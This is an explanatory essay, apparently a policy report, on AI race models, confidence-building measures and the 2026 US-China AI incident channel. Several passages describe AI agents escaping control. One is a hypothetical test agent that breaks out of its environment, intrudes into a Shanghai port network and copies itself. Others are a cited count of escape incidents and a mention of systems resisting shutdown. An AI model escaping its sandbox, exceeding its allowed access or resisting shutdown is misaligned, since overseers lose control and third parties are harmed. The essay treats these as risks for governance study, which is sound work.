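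This reassuring result has two weaknesses. First, a rival might try something far short of all-out war, such as sabotaging data centres, and misjudge how far the conflict would spread. Second, leaders who expected to lose their state altogether might value its survival so highly that even terrible destruction seemed a smaller loss. Patell and Guest warn that a government in this position could accept a risk of nuclear war.

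A rising state can sometimes make its rivals less likely to attack by limiting its own new strength. Fearon points to European diplomacy before the twentieth century, when a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains for this reason. Sharing access to advanced AI or signaling restraint might serve a similar purpose, but either would have to remain credible after the balance of power had changed.

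### When both developers pace and when both race

A race to build AI can be dangerous even if nobody considers an attack. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. But a company that slows down may only help a rival overtake it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would pace without being forced to. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

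In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed, *g*, that is slower than full speed.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a disaster hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard stays the same or grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. During a pause, existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

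A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrink at the smaller rate *β* as its rival's does. When both race at full speed, their profits therefore grow at rate *α − β*. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*, so a higher *r* means less patience. If two equally capable firms start exactly at the safety threshold and the hazard above it is a constant *λ*, the value of each strategy, as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, is:

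*both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))*

*both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)*

Suppose *r* = 0.10, *α − β* = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms pace, each gets 1 / 0.08 = 12.5. If both race with a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster per year, each gets 1 / 0.11 = 9.1. If both race with a hazard of 0.01, each gets 1 / 0.07 = 14.3, which is more than they get by pacing.

These figures compare what the firms earn if both do the same thing, but they don't show whether either firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. If neither would, the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. To find the equilibria, Fudenberg and Koh compare the hazard with two cutoffs, *(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the threshold is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but racing in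 all circumstances is not. If the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the varying hazard.

With the numbers above, the lower cutoff is 0.02. The upper cutoff also depends on *α* itself. If *α* is 0.12 and *β* is 0.08, it is 0.06, and the three regions look like this:

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
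|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 7.1 | Pacing only |

Diplomacy could help most in the case shown in the middle row. Both firms would be better off if both paced, yet each will race if it expects the other to race no matter what it does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this region, a slightly more advanced firm slows down until a rival that always races has caught up, then resumes racing. The firm gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and its payoff falls from 0.3448 to 0.3396 per unit of initial profit. So a company that slows down alone may lose money even when both would gain from slowing down together.

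The top row, with a hazard of 0.01, is more worrying. Neither firm would want a mutual agreement to pace, because racing makes both of them richer on average. But if they kept racing at that hazard, the chance of a disaster within 50 years would be about 39%. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and they discount distant losses heavily. If a disaster would kill people who own no shares in either firm, those people would gain greatly from restraint, but they have no part in the bargain. Better communication between the firms would not solve this. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted other people's losses.

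Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the threshold can then grow faster. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the value of pacing would rise to 14.7, slightly more than the 14.3 from racing at a hazard of 0.01, so pacing would become an equilibrium. In this model, technical safety work and cooperation between rivals reinforce each other.

If capabilities are already far enough above the threshold, firms prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose them to too much danger in the meantime. An agreement to pace would therefore be easier to reach early.

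### Secret progress

Up to this point the firms could see each other's progress, but AI companies often use more capable systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between development and deployment. A firm can race during the delay without its rival finding out until the new system appears. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is a year, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to half a year of progress at full speed.

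When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms will not pace, no matter how short the delay is. When it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough that the threat of a renewed race still deters cheating.

The longest delay that pacing could survive depends heavily on the hazard. With the values used in the table, the limit is about 15 years at a hazard of 0.05, far longer than any company is likely to keep a system to itself. At a hazard of 0.022, just above the lower cutoff, it is about seven and a half months, so transparency matters most when pacing is only slightly more attractive than racing.

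Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an independent evaluator in each company could shorten the delay, because the evaluator would report on systems before release. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that growing computing power would leave less time to respond to a secret advance during a long pause.

Knowing more about each other may not always make rivals safer. According to Gan, a 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on international technology races compares countries' choices about safety when they have different information about each other's capabilities. A country might take more time for testing if it learned its rival was far behind, but drop its remaining precautions if it learned its rival was about to win.

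### Racing because the rival will race anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of the AI race, in which developers sacrifice safety to finish first. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, each developer decides once, at the start, and cannot respond later to what its rivals do. Such a model can show why competition makes developers careless, but it leaves out the possibility that they hold back because a rival would punish them for speeding up.

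*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies the last stage of a race, when two players could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy takes all or nearly all of the prize. If the system is misaligned, both players suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

Suppose that deploying a safe system wins a prize worth 5, deployment costs 1, each player loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The player who deploys can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1. The other player gets no prize but bears the same risk of catastrophe, so it can expect −4. A player who deploys therefore loses on average, but loses less than if the rival deployed instead. Tan calls the range of prizes that produce this situation the "suicide region". In this example, it covers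 every prize worth between 1.25 and 6.25.

A worse catastrophe does not make the players more cautious. Both players bear the expected cost of a catastrophe, 0.2 × 20 = 4, whoever goes first, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. If the catastrophe cost 40 instead of 20, a player would still rather go first for any prize above 1.25, but deployment would be a losing bet for any prize below 11.25, making the suicide region twice as wide.

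A developer who believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, going first reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Both developers could reason this way, although at least one of them would be wrong about whose system is safer.

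Tan's conclusion appears to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that more danger makes pacing easier. The difference comes from what each model assumes about the rival. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can adjust their speed in response to each other, so if one holds back, the other may do the same. In Tan's model, a player compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −1, so a player who was confident that the rival would wait would also wait.

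Tan recognises that timing assumptions matter. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He argues that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. Whether the suicide region exists therefore depends largely on whether a rival would deploy an unsafe system no matter what, and whether it could prove that it would not.

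Tan suggests making developers post a large sum that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. But for the full effect, the sum would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. The other main proposal is to share the gains. In the example above, guaranteeing the second player about 44% of them would be enough to prevent premature deployment. But this faces Fearon's commitment problem, because a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to hand over the promised share.

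Verification can help while both sides are far from AGI, since a developer has time to test its system if it knows its rival cannot deploy yet. Near the end of the race, verification could do harm, because a developer that learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the gains.

### Matching the tool to the problem

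These models suggest different remedies for different failures:

| Why restraint fails | Tool meant to help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals misjudge each other's strength or plans | Hotlines, advance notice and exchanges of information | Governments have reasons to bluff or keep secrets |
| Rivals do not believe each other's words | Costly signals, supported by unofficial dialogue | Some signals make war more likely |
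| One side will soon be too strong to be held to its promises | Verified limits that slow the shift in power, or institutions that guarantee the weaker side a share | The stronger side may later ignore them |
| Striking first brings a large advantage | Arms control that makes a surprise attack harder | The weapons may be hard to count or inspect |
| Each developer races because it expects the other to race | An agreement to slow down together, perhaps with a mediator's help | Both have to move at about the same time |
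| Developers can advance in secret | Inspections and outside evaluators | Inspectors may expose valuable secrets |
| Developers would not bear most of the harm | Liability rules and regulation | Some authority has to cover every serious competitor |
| The winner takes everything | An agreement to share the gains | The winner has a strong reason to break it |

A remedy for one cause of conflict can make another worse. If two governments are close to war because of a misunderstanding, opening their laboratories to each other could calm them. But if one of them is about to gain overwhelming power and cannot credibly promise restraint, its rival could use the same openness to decide when to attack. The difficulty of making credible promises might also arise between people and an AI system that was growing more powerful, since any bargain would have to hold after the balance of power changed.

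## Hotlines, incident notices and other confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are meant to keep rivals from misjudging each other's plans, which is one of the problems in these models. Governments find them easier to accept than limits because they don't restrict either side's forces or research. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

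### How a confidence-building measure works

Suppose a country moves 25,000 soldiers towards its border for a training exercise. Its neighbour sees them in satellite pictures but cannot tell whether they have come to train or to invade. The neighbour calls up its reserves to be safe, and the first country now sees an army gathering on the other side.

The first country can prevent this by writing to the neighbour's defence ministry three weeks ahead with the size, place, dates and purpose of the exercise. The neighbour compares the notice with what it sees. If the troops stay in the announced area and go home on the announced day, the neighbour has no reason to mobilise. If 60,000 troops arrive, or if they stay past the end date, the mismatch is an early warning.

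Nobody has to enforce this arrangement as long as both governments want to avoid an accidental war. The country holding the exercise sends the notice because it would suffer if its neighbour panicked. If it stopped sending notices, the neighbour would lose some information but none of its defences. A promise to give up weapons carries more risk, since a government that keeps its word while its rival cheats could lose a war.

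An attacker can also announce an exercise to hide its preparations. Egypt disguised its preparations for the October 1973 war against Israel as manoeuvres. Notices therefore work best when the recipient can check them. Even accurate notices do not solve commitment problems.

### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which began operating at the end of August. It used teletype rather than telephone, so each side had a written text and some time to translate it and think.

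Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the US Navy sent aircraft towards the scene that Soviet commanders could have mistaken for the start of an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Hotlines can also carry threats. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

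A less famous agreement from 1971 is closer to what governments now want for AI, because it specified which events required notification and what else had to be done. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless.

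Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war, because we cannot observe how the Cold War would have gone without it. The case for it rests on episodes like the *Liberty* incident, in which a hotline message corrected a likely misreading.

### Rules for ships and exercises

The evidence is somewhat better for the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972. American and Soviet warships had often harassed each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required ships conducting surveillance to keep a safe distance, and required three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger navigation. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

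By American counts, dangerous encounters fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the decline, but the yearly meetings continued even when relations were bad again in the early 1980s. The rules did not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage.

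On land, European states, the United States and Canada built up their rules in stages:

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | The host may invite them | The host must invite them, usually from 17,000 troops |
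| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

The Helsinki rules were easy to evade. In September 1981, while the Solidarity trade union was challenging communist rule in Poland, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise nearby and left the number of troops out of its notice. Under the Stockholm rules, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, which the Soviet Union would not have allowed a few years earlier. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, so the new rules were partly a result of better relations as well as a cause of them.

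Ukraine invoked the successor to these rules in February 2022, when it formally asked Russia to explain the troops massing on its border. Russia did not answer and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure is meant to correct misreadings of military activity, and the invasion did not result from one.

### When the other side does not answer

Communication between the American and Chinese armed forces has often failed when relations were worst. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister the same day, and China refused. A few months later the Pentagon said China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests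 for senior-level talks since 2021. High-level military talks resumed only after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023.

The two governments seem to want different things from such channels, a disagreement that better equipment would not resolve. American officials treat them as a safety measure that should work especially in bad times. Chinese officials have tended to treat talks as something a rival earns through good behaviour, and some suspect that a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder near China's coast.

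### The measures proposed for AI in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on adapting these tools to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), distinguish three dangers. A system may malfunction, people may use it badly and inflame a crisis, or uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave may make it harder for a state to signal its intentions.

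Shoker and colleagues list seven measures. Companies and governments have since taken up most of them in some form:

| Measure | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026 |
| Incident sharing | The same channel would serve this purpose; California also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state |
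| Model, transparency and system cards, which describe a system's abilities and risks | Leading American developers publish them routinely, as OpenAI already did for GPT-4 |
| Content provenance and watermarks, which show that AI made a picture or text | Partial: some companies add them, and China has required labels since September 2025 |
| Collaborative red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025; American and British government institutes test models too |
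| Table-top exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis | Absent from the published terms of the September 2026 agreement |
| Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Developers and institutes publish some tests; American officials expected to exchange testing methods with China |

The most widely used measures are ones a company can adopt alone or with a friendly government. Chinese officials can read an American system card, for example, but it was not written to answer the questions that would worry them in a crisis.

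Shoker and colleagues argue that voluntary measures suit AI because the technology changes quickly and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Few parties have to agree to a voluntary measure, and they can revise or drop it if it no longer fits. A modest measure can also grow into a formal rule, as happened between Helsinki and Stockholm. They also point out that safety research and performance research are largely separate, so rivals could share safety tests without helping each other build stronger models. This is true of many tests but less true of incidents, because a full account of how a model broke into a network could teach the recipient how to do it.

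### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report of 18 September 2026 about a near miss during that spring's war with Iran. American special operations analysts had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

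Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Huxiu links the proposal to the CNN report, but neither government has publicly done so, and two days is very little time to prepare such a proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted and that the agenda left out US chip export controls. Bessent had dangers such as runaway AI agents in mind, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

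The two governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, in nearly identical terms. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
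| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House presented it as a term both sides would use, but the Chinese version keeps "AI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The difference in wording is harmless unless American officials come to read "SI incidents" as covering only the most powerful systems. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). That work could matter more in a case like the cargo ship, where the danger came from soldiers acting on a faulty report.

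Neither text specifies which incidents call for an alert or what an alert should contain. Huxiu reports that China had not made clear who would take the calls at its end and wanted reciprocity so that Washington could not decide alone what counted as a serious threat to national security. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that a Chinese official involved in the negotiations said time had been very short and the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The account lists topics for that meeting, including a shared scale of AI risks, the events each side must report, the deadline for reporting them, the information to share, and the consequences for a government that fails to report. It also argues that without reports there would be no collection of cases to show how such risks develop.

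The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first conversation about AI in those negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Diplomats from the two countries had already met once about AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but set up nothing lasting. The trade talks give AI a regular place on the agenda of two senior officials, but tariff disputes could disrupt the dialogue. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

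### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

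Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but its account of the meeting does not mention the dialogue or the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. A three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day produced a declaration on global security but no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

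It is unclear whether officials also held a session of the dialogue separate from the leaders' conversation. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the exchange on 24 November as scheduled for that month. Neither government has published thresholds or procedures for the channel, and the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

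The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him applying the rule to "any military decisions" at one point in an interview and only to a "major military operation" at another. The narrower version would not rule out a drone that picks its own targets in a small engagement.

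Either version would go further than the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither side gave up much by making that statement, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision, and outsiders cannot check whether they keep to it. It still has some value, because officials can cite it when they ask how the other side uses AI in its nuclear forces. But human involvement is a weak safeguard if the people involved accept the AI's output. In the cargo ship case, humans made every decision, including the decisions to launch aircraft.

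### A hypothetical alert

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment, breaks into the network of a port operator in Shanghai and uses the computers there to continue its task. If Chinese engineers noticed an intrusion from the United States into a port that their navy would need in a war over Taiwan, they would have good reason to suspect the American government.

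An early message could prevent that conclusion. It would state that the intruder is a company's test system and that no government ordered the attack. It would also give the time the attack began, the network addresses the system used and the steps the company has taken to stop it. The engineers could compare these details with their own records and lock the agent out much sooner.

Before Beijing receives that message, the company has to notice the escape and tell Washington quickly. But California's law generally allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the report goes to a state office. American officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on, and they have no agreed threshold to apply. Huxiu cites a British organisation's count of 306 incidents of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day. Most must have been minor.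 If governments reported them all, the recipients would soon stop reading the reports, but if each government sets its own threshold, it will be tempted to leave out embarrassing cases.

Deciding what the message can include would cause another delay. Details that help the port's engineers may also expose a software flaw that American intelligence agencies use, or show how capable an unreleased model is. Lawyers and security officials might spend the weekend removing the details that would make the message convincing.

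Beijing then has to believe the report, although a government that had ordered the attack might also blame an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials start out thinking an accident and an attack equally likely, and that Washington would report 90% of real accidents and falsely report an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks. A report would then raise the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 50% to 75%. If Washington would falsely report an accident after 90% of attacks, the chance would stay at 50%. Details that Chinese engineers can check are valuable because they make false reports harder to write.

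In the first case, a rival that heard nothing would lower its estimate of the chance that the event was an accident to one in eight. Once a channel exists, a rival expects to hear about accidents and becomes more suspicious when it hears nothing. A company that hid its mistake for a week could therefore leave the two countries worse off than if they had never set up the channel.

The emergency may continue even if Beijing believes the message. If the agent has copied itself to other Chinese computers, the company will want logs from those machines, and China may want access to the model to understand how it behaves. The September agreement doesn't require either side to help, whereas the 1971 nuclear agreement required the owner of the weapon to make it safe. Responsibility would be even harder to assign if the agent ran on a freely downloadable Chinese model that someone in a third country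 had modified. The developer might know nothing about it, and each government could reasonably argue that it was not responsible for reporting the incident.

Practice would shorten some of these delays. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Officials could agree on a short standard form in advance and send test messages every week, though the operators of the Moscow hotline did so far more often. They could also rehearse a case like this one in the kind of table-top exercise that the 2023 workshop proposed.

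### Confidence-building or arms control?

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) proposes judging the agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, by whether it makes the two governments less opaque to each other and reduces the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan argues that it is wrong to judge the agreement by whether it slows AI development, a standard by which it looks feeble. The dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they come with no verification or enforcement and would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them.

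This approach also explains why the deal was possible. Both governments see AI as central to their rivalry. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Yet both worry about what AI could do in a crisis. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. A government with both concerns can accept a hotline even while it refuses a cap on its own research. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so the two sides may disagree about which incidents are dangerous. For example, China might treat a chatbot that spread banned political material as a serious incident, while the United States might see it as free speech.

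Critics can reply that governments may talk instead of exercising restraint. The September deal followed weeks of public calls for stricter regulation, and announcing a hotline at a summit lets leaders appear to have answered those calls. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the two countries discussing guardrails even as Trump rejected them in public. In Shenzhen, Trump endorsed minimum guardrails and, on the same day, opposed strong regulation of AI. A hotline might even encourage risk-taking if developers and officials believe they can explain an accident away.

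The Cold War provides some evidence that confidence-building measures don't crowd out limits on weapons. The superpowers signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles came a day after the agreement on incidents at sea. Better relations at the time probably led to both kinds of agreement. But the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, so two decades of hotlines and notices were not enough on their own to stop the buildup.

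The objection is more convincing about timing, because an alert comes after something has gone wrong, which may be too late if the system can resist shutdown. Abiri therefore wants the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would mean constraining companies, and governments would need far more trust in each other, or far better ways to verify compliance, than a hotline requires.

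## Reassuring a rival: costly signals and unofficial dialogue

A government can learn over a hotline that an intrusion was an accident, but not what its rival would do with overwhelming power. A government that doesn't want to dominate anyone needs another way to show it. Political scientists call this reassurance, and they have tested their theories of it mainly on the Cold War. Patell and Guest apply the same theory to a future in which AI might let one country dominate the rest.

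### Why cheap promises fail

An aggressive state has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to promise peace, because the promise requires no sacrifice and may put its victim off guard. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) concluded that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. They need an action that is too risky for an aggressive state but acceptable to a peaceful one.

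In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes turned Kydd's model into a laboratory game. Each player is either peaceful or aggressive and knows only its own type. In each of two rounds, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. In the second round, a peaceful player earns 3 points if both cooperate, 2 if only the other player cooperates, 1 if neither does, and 0 if it alone cooperates. An aggressive player earns 3 points if only the other player cooperates and 2 if both do. Each point is worth a third of a dollar.

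Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful. If there were only one round, even a peaceful player who was sure that a peaceful counterpart would cooperate could expect only 1/3 × 3 = 1 from cooperating, compared with 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.33 from refusing. Two peaceful players would therefore both refuse, and each would earn 1 instead of 3.

An earlier round can solve this problem if its stakes are right. The table shows what each type can expect over both rounds, assuming that the other player cooperates in the first round only if it is peaceful and that peaceful players then trust anyone who cooperated.

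| First-round stakes, as a multiple of the second | Peaceful player cooperates first | Peaceful player refuses | Aggressive player cooperates first | Aggressive player refuses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1.87 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 2.47 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 6.00 |

When the stakes are 0.2, even an aggressive player gains by cooperating at first, because it can betray the other player later for more, so cooperation is not evidence of good intentions. When the stakes are 3, neither type risks cooperating. When they are 0.8, only a peaceful player cooperates, so a player's choice reveals its type. Kydd showed that there is always a middle range of stakes that separates the two types, however little the players trust each other at the start.

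Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. As predicted, a cooperative first move was a more reliable sign of a peaceful player when the stakes were higher. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of these moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when players began with a one-in-three chance of facing a peaceful counterpart, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. In Kydd's theory, initial mistrust should have mattered less. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but the experiment had clear rules and known odds, which Washington and Beijing lack.

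### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's own historical test was the end of the Cold War, and *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) summarises the results. In 1985 the Soviet Union proposed to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles. These proposals required little sacrifice and had little effect on what American leaders, commentators and newspapers believed about Soviet motives. Opinion changed after Moscow accepted the American demand to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut its conventional forces unilaterally and let anti-communist revolutions succeed in eastern Europe, which an expansionist leader would hardly have given up just to appear peaceful.

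Kydd's account fits the order of events, but the Soviet economy was failing in the same years. Americans may have become less afraid because the Soviet Union was weaker, as well as because they trusted its leaders more.

Walsh criticizes Kydd on different grounds, for treating each state as a single decision-maker. A state that makes a concession has to persuade several people in the other state who can block a response. The United States agreed to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow but offered little economic help, which arguably mattered more to the Soviet Union. Democrats in Congress wanted to give more, but President George H. W. Bush's administration blocked them. Chinese restraint on AI could likewise convince an American president without changing what Congress is willing to offer in return.

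### Osgood's graduated concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed building trust through many small steps. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. One side announces a conciliatory step in advance, invites the other to respond in some way, and carries the step out without waiting for an agreement. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger. *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes Osgood's rules, under which a government should vary the type and place of its initiatives and continue them for a long time even if the rival does not respond at once. Each step must be small enough that a betrayal would not endanger the country.

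In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers. The hotline agreement followed within days, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests within about two months. According to Russia Matters, both sides then announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and modest troop withdrawals in central Europe, without negotiating the details.

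By autumn the exchange had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed West German objections, the approaching election year and Washington's fear of losing control once the Soviets began offering their own initiatives.

This was probably not a test of Osgood's plan. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes Kennedy as familiar with Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that he had not heard of GRIT until decades later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The nonproliferation researcher Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, once as a copy sent by someone in Michigan, but this proves only that it reached the White House.

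The 1963 steps also required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of tests the year before, and neither side gave up anything it could not take back. By Kydd's reasoning, the steps should have persuaded hardly anyone, so fear after the Cuban missile crisis may explain more of the thaw than the signals do.

Other American and Soviet initiatives failed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts how President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that each superpower let the other fly over its territory to check for war preparations. Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a conditional halt to nuclear tests. Both sides hurried to finish more tests before a joint moratorium began that autumn. The moratorium collapsed in 1961 when the Soviets resumed testing.

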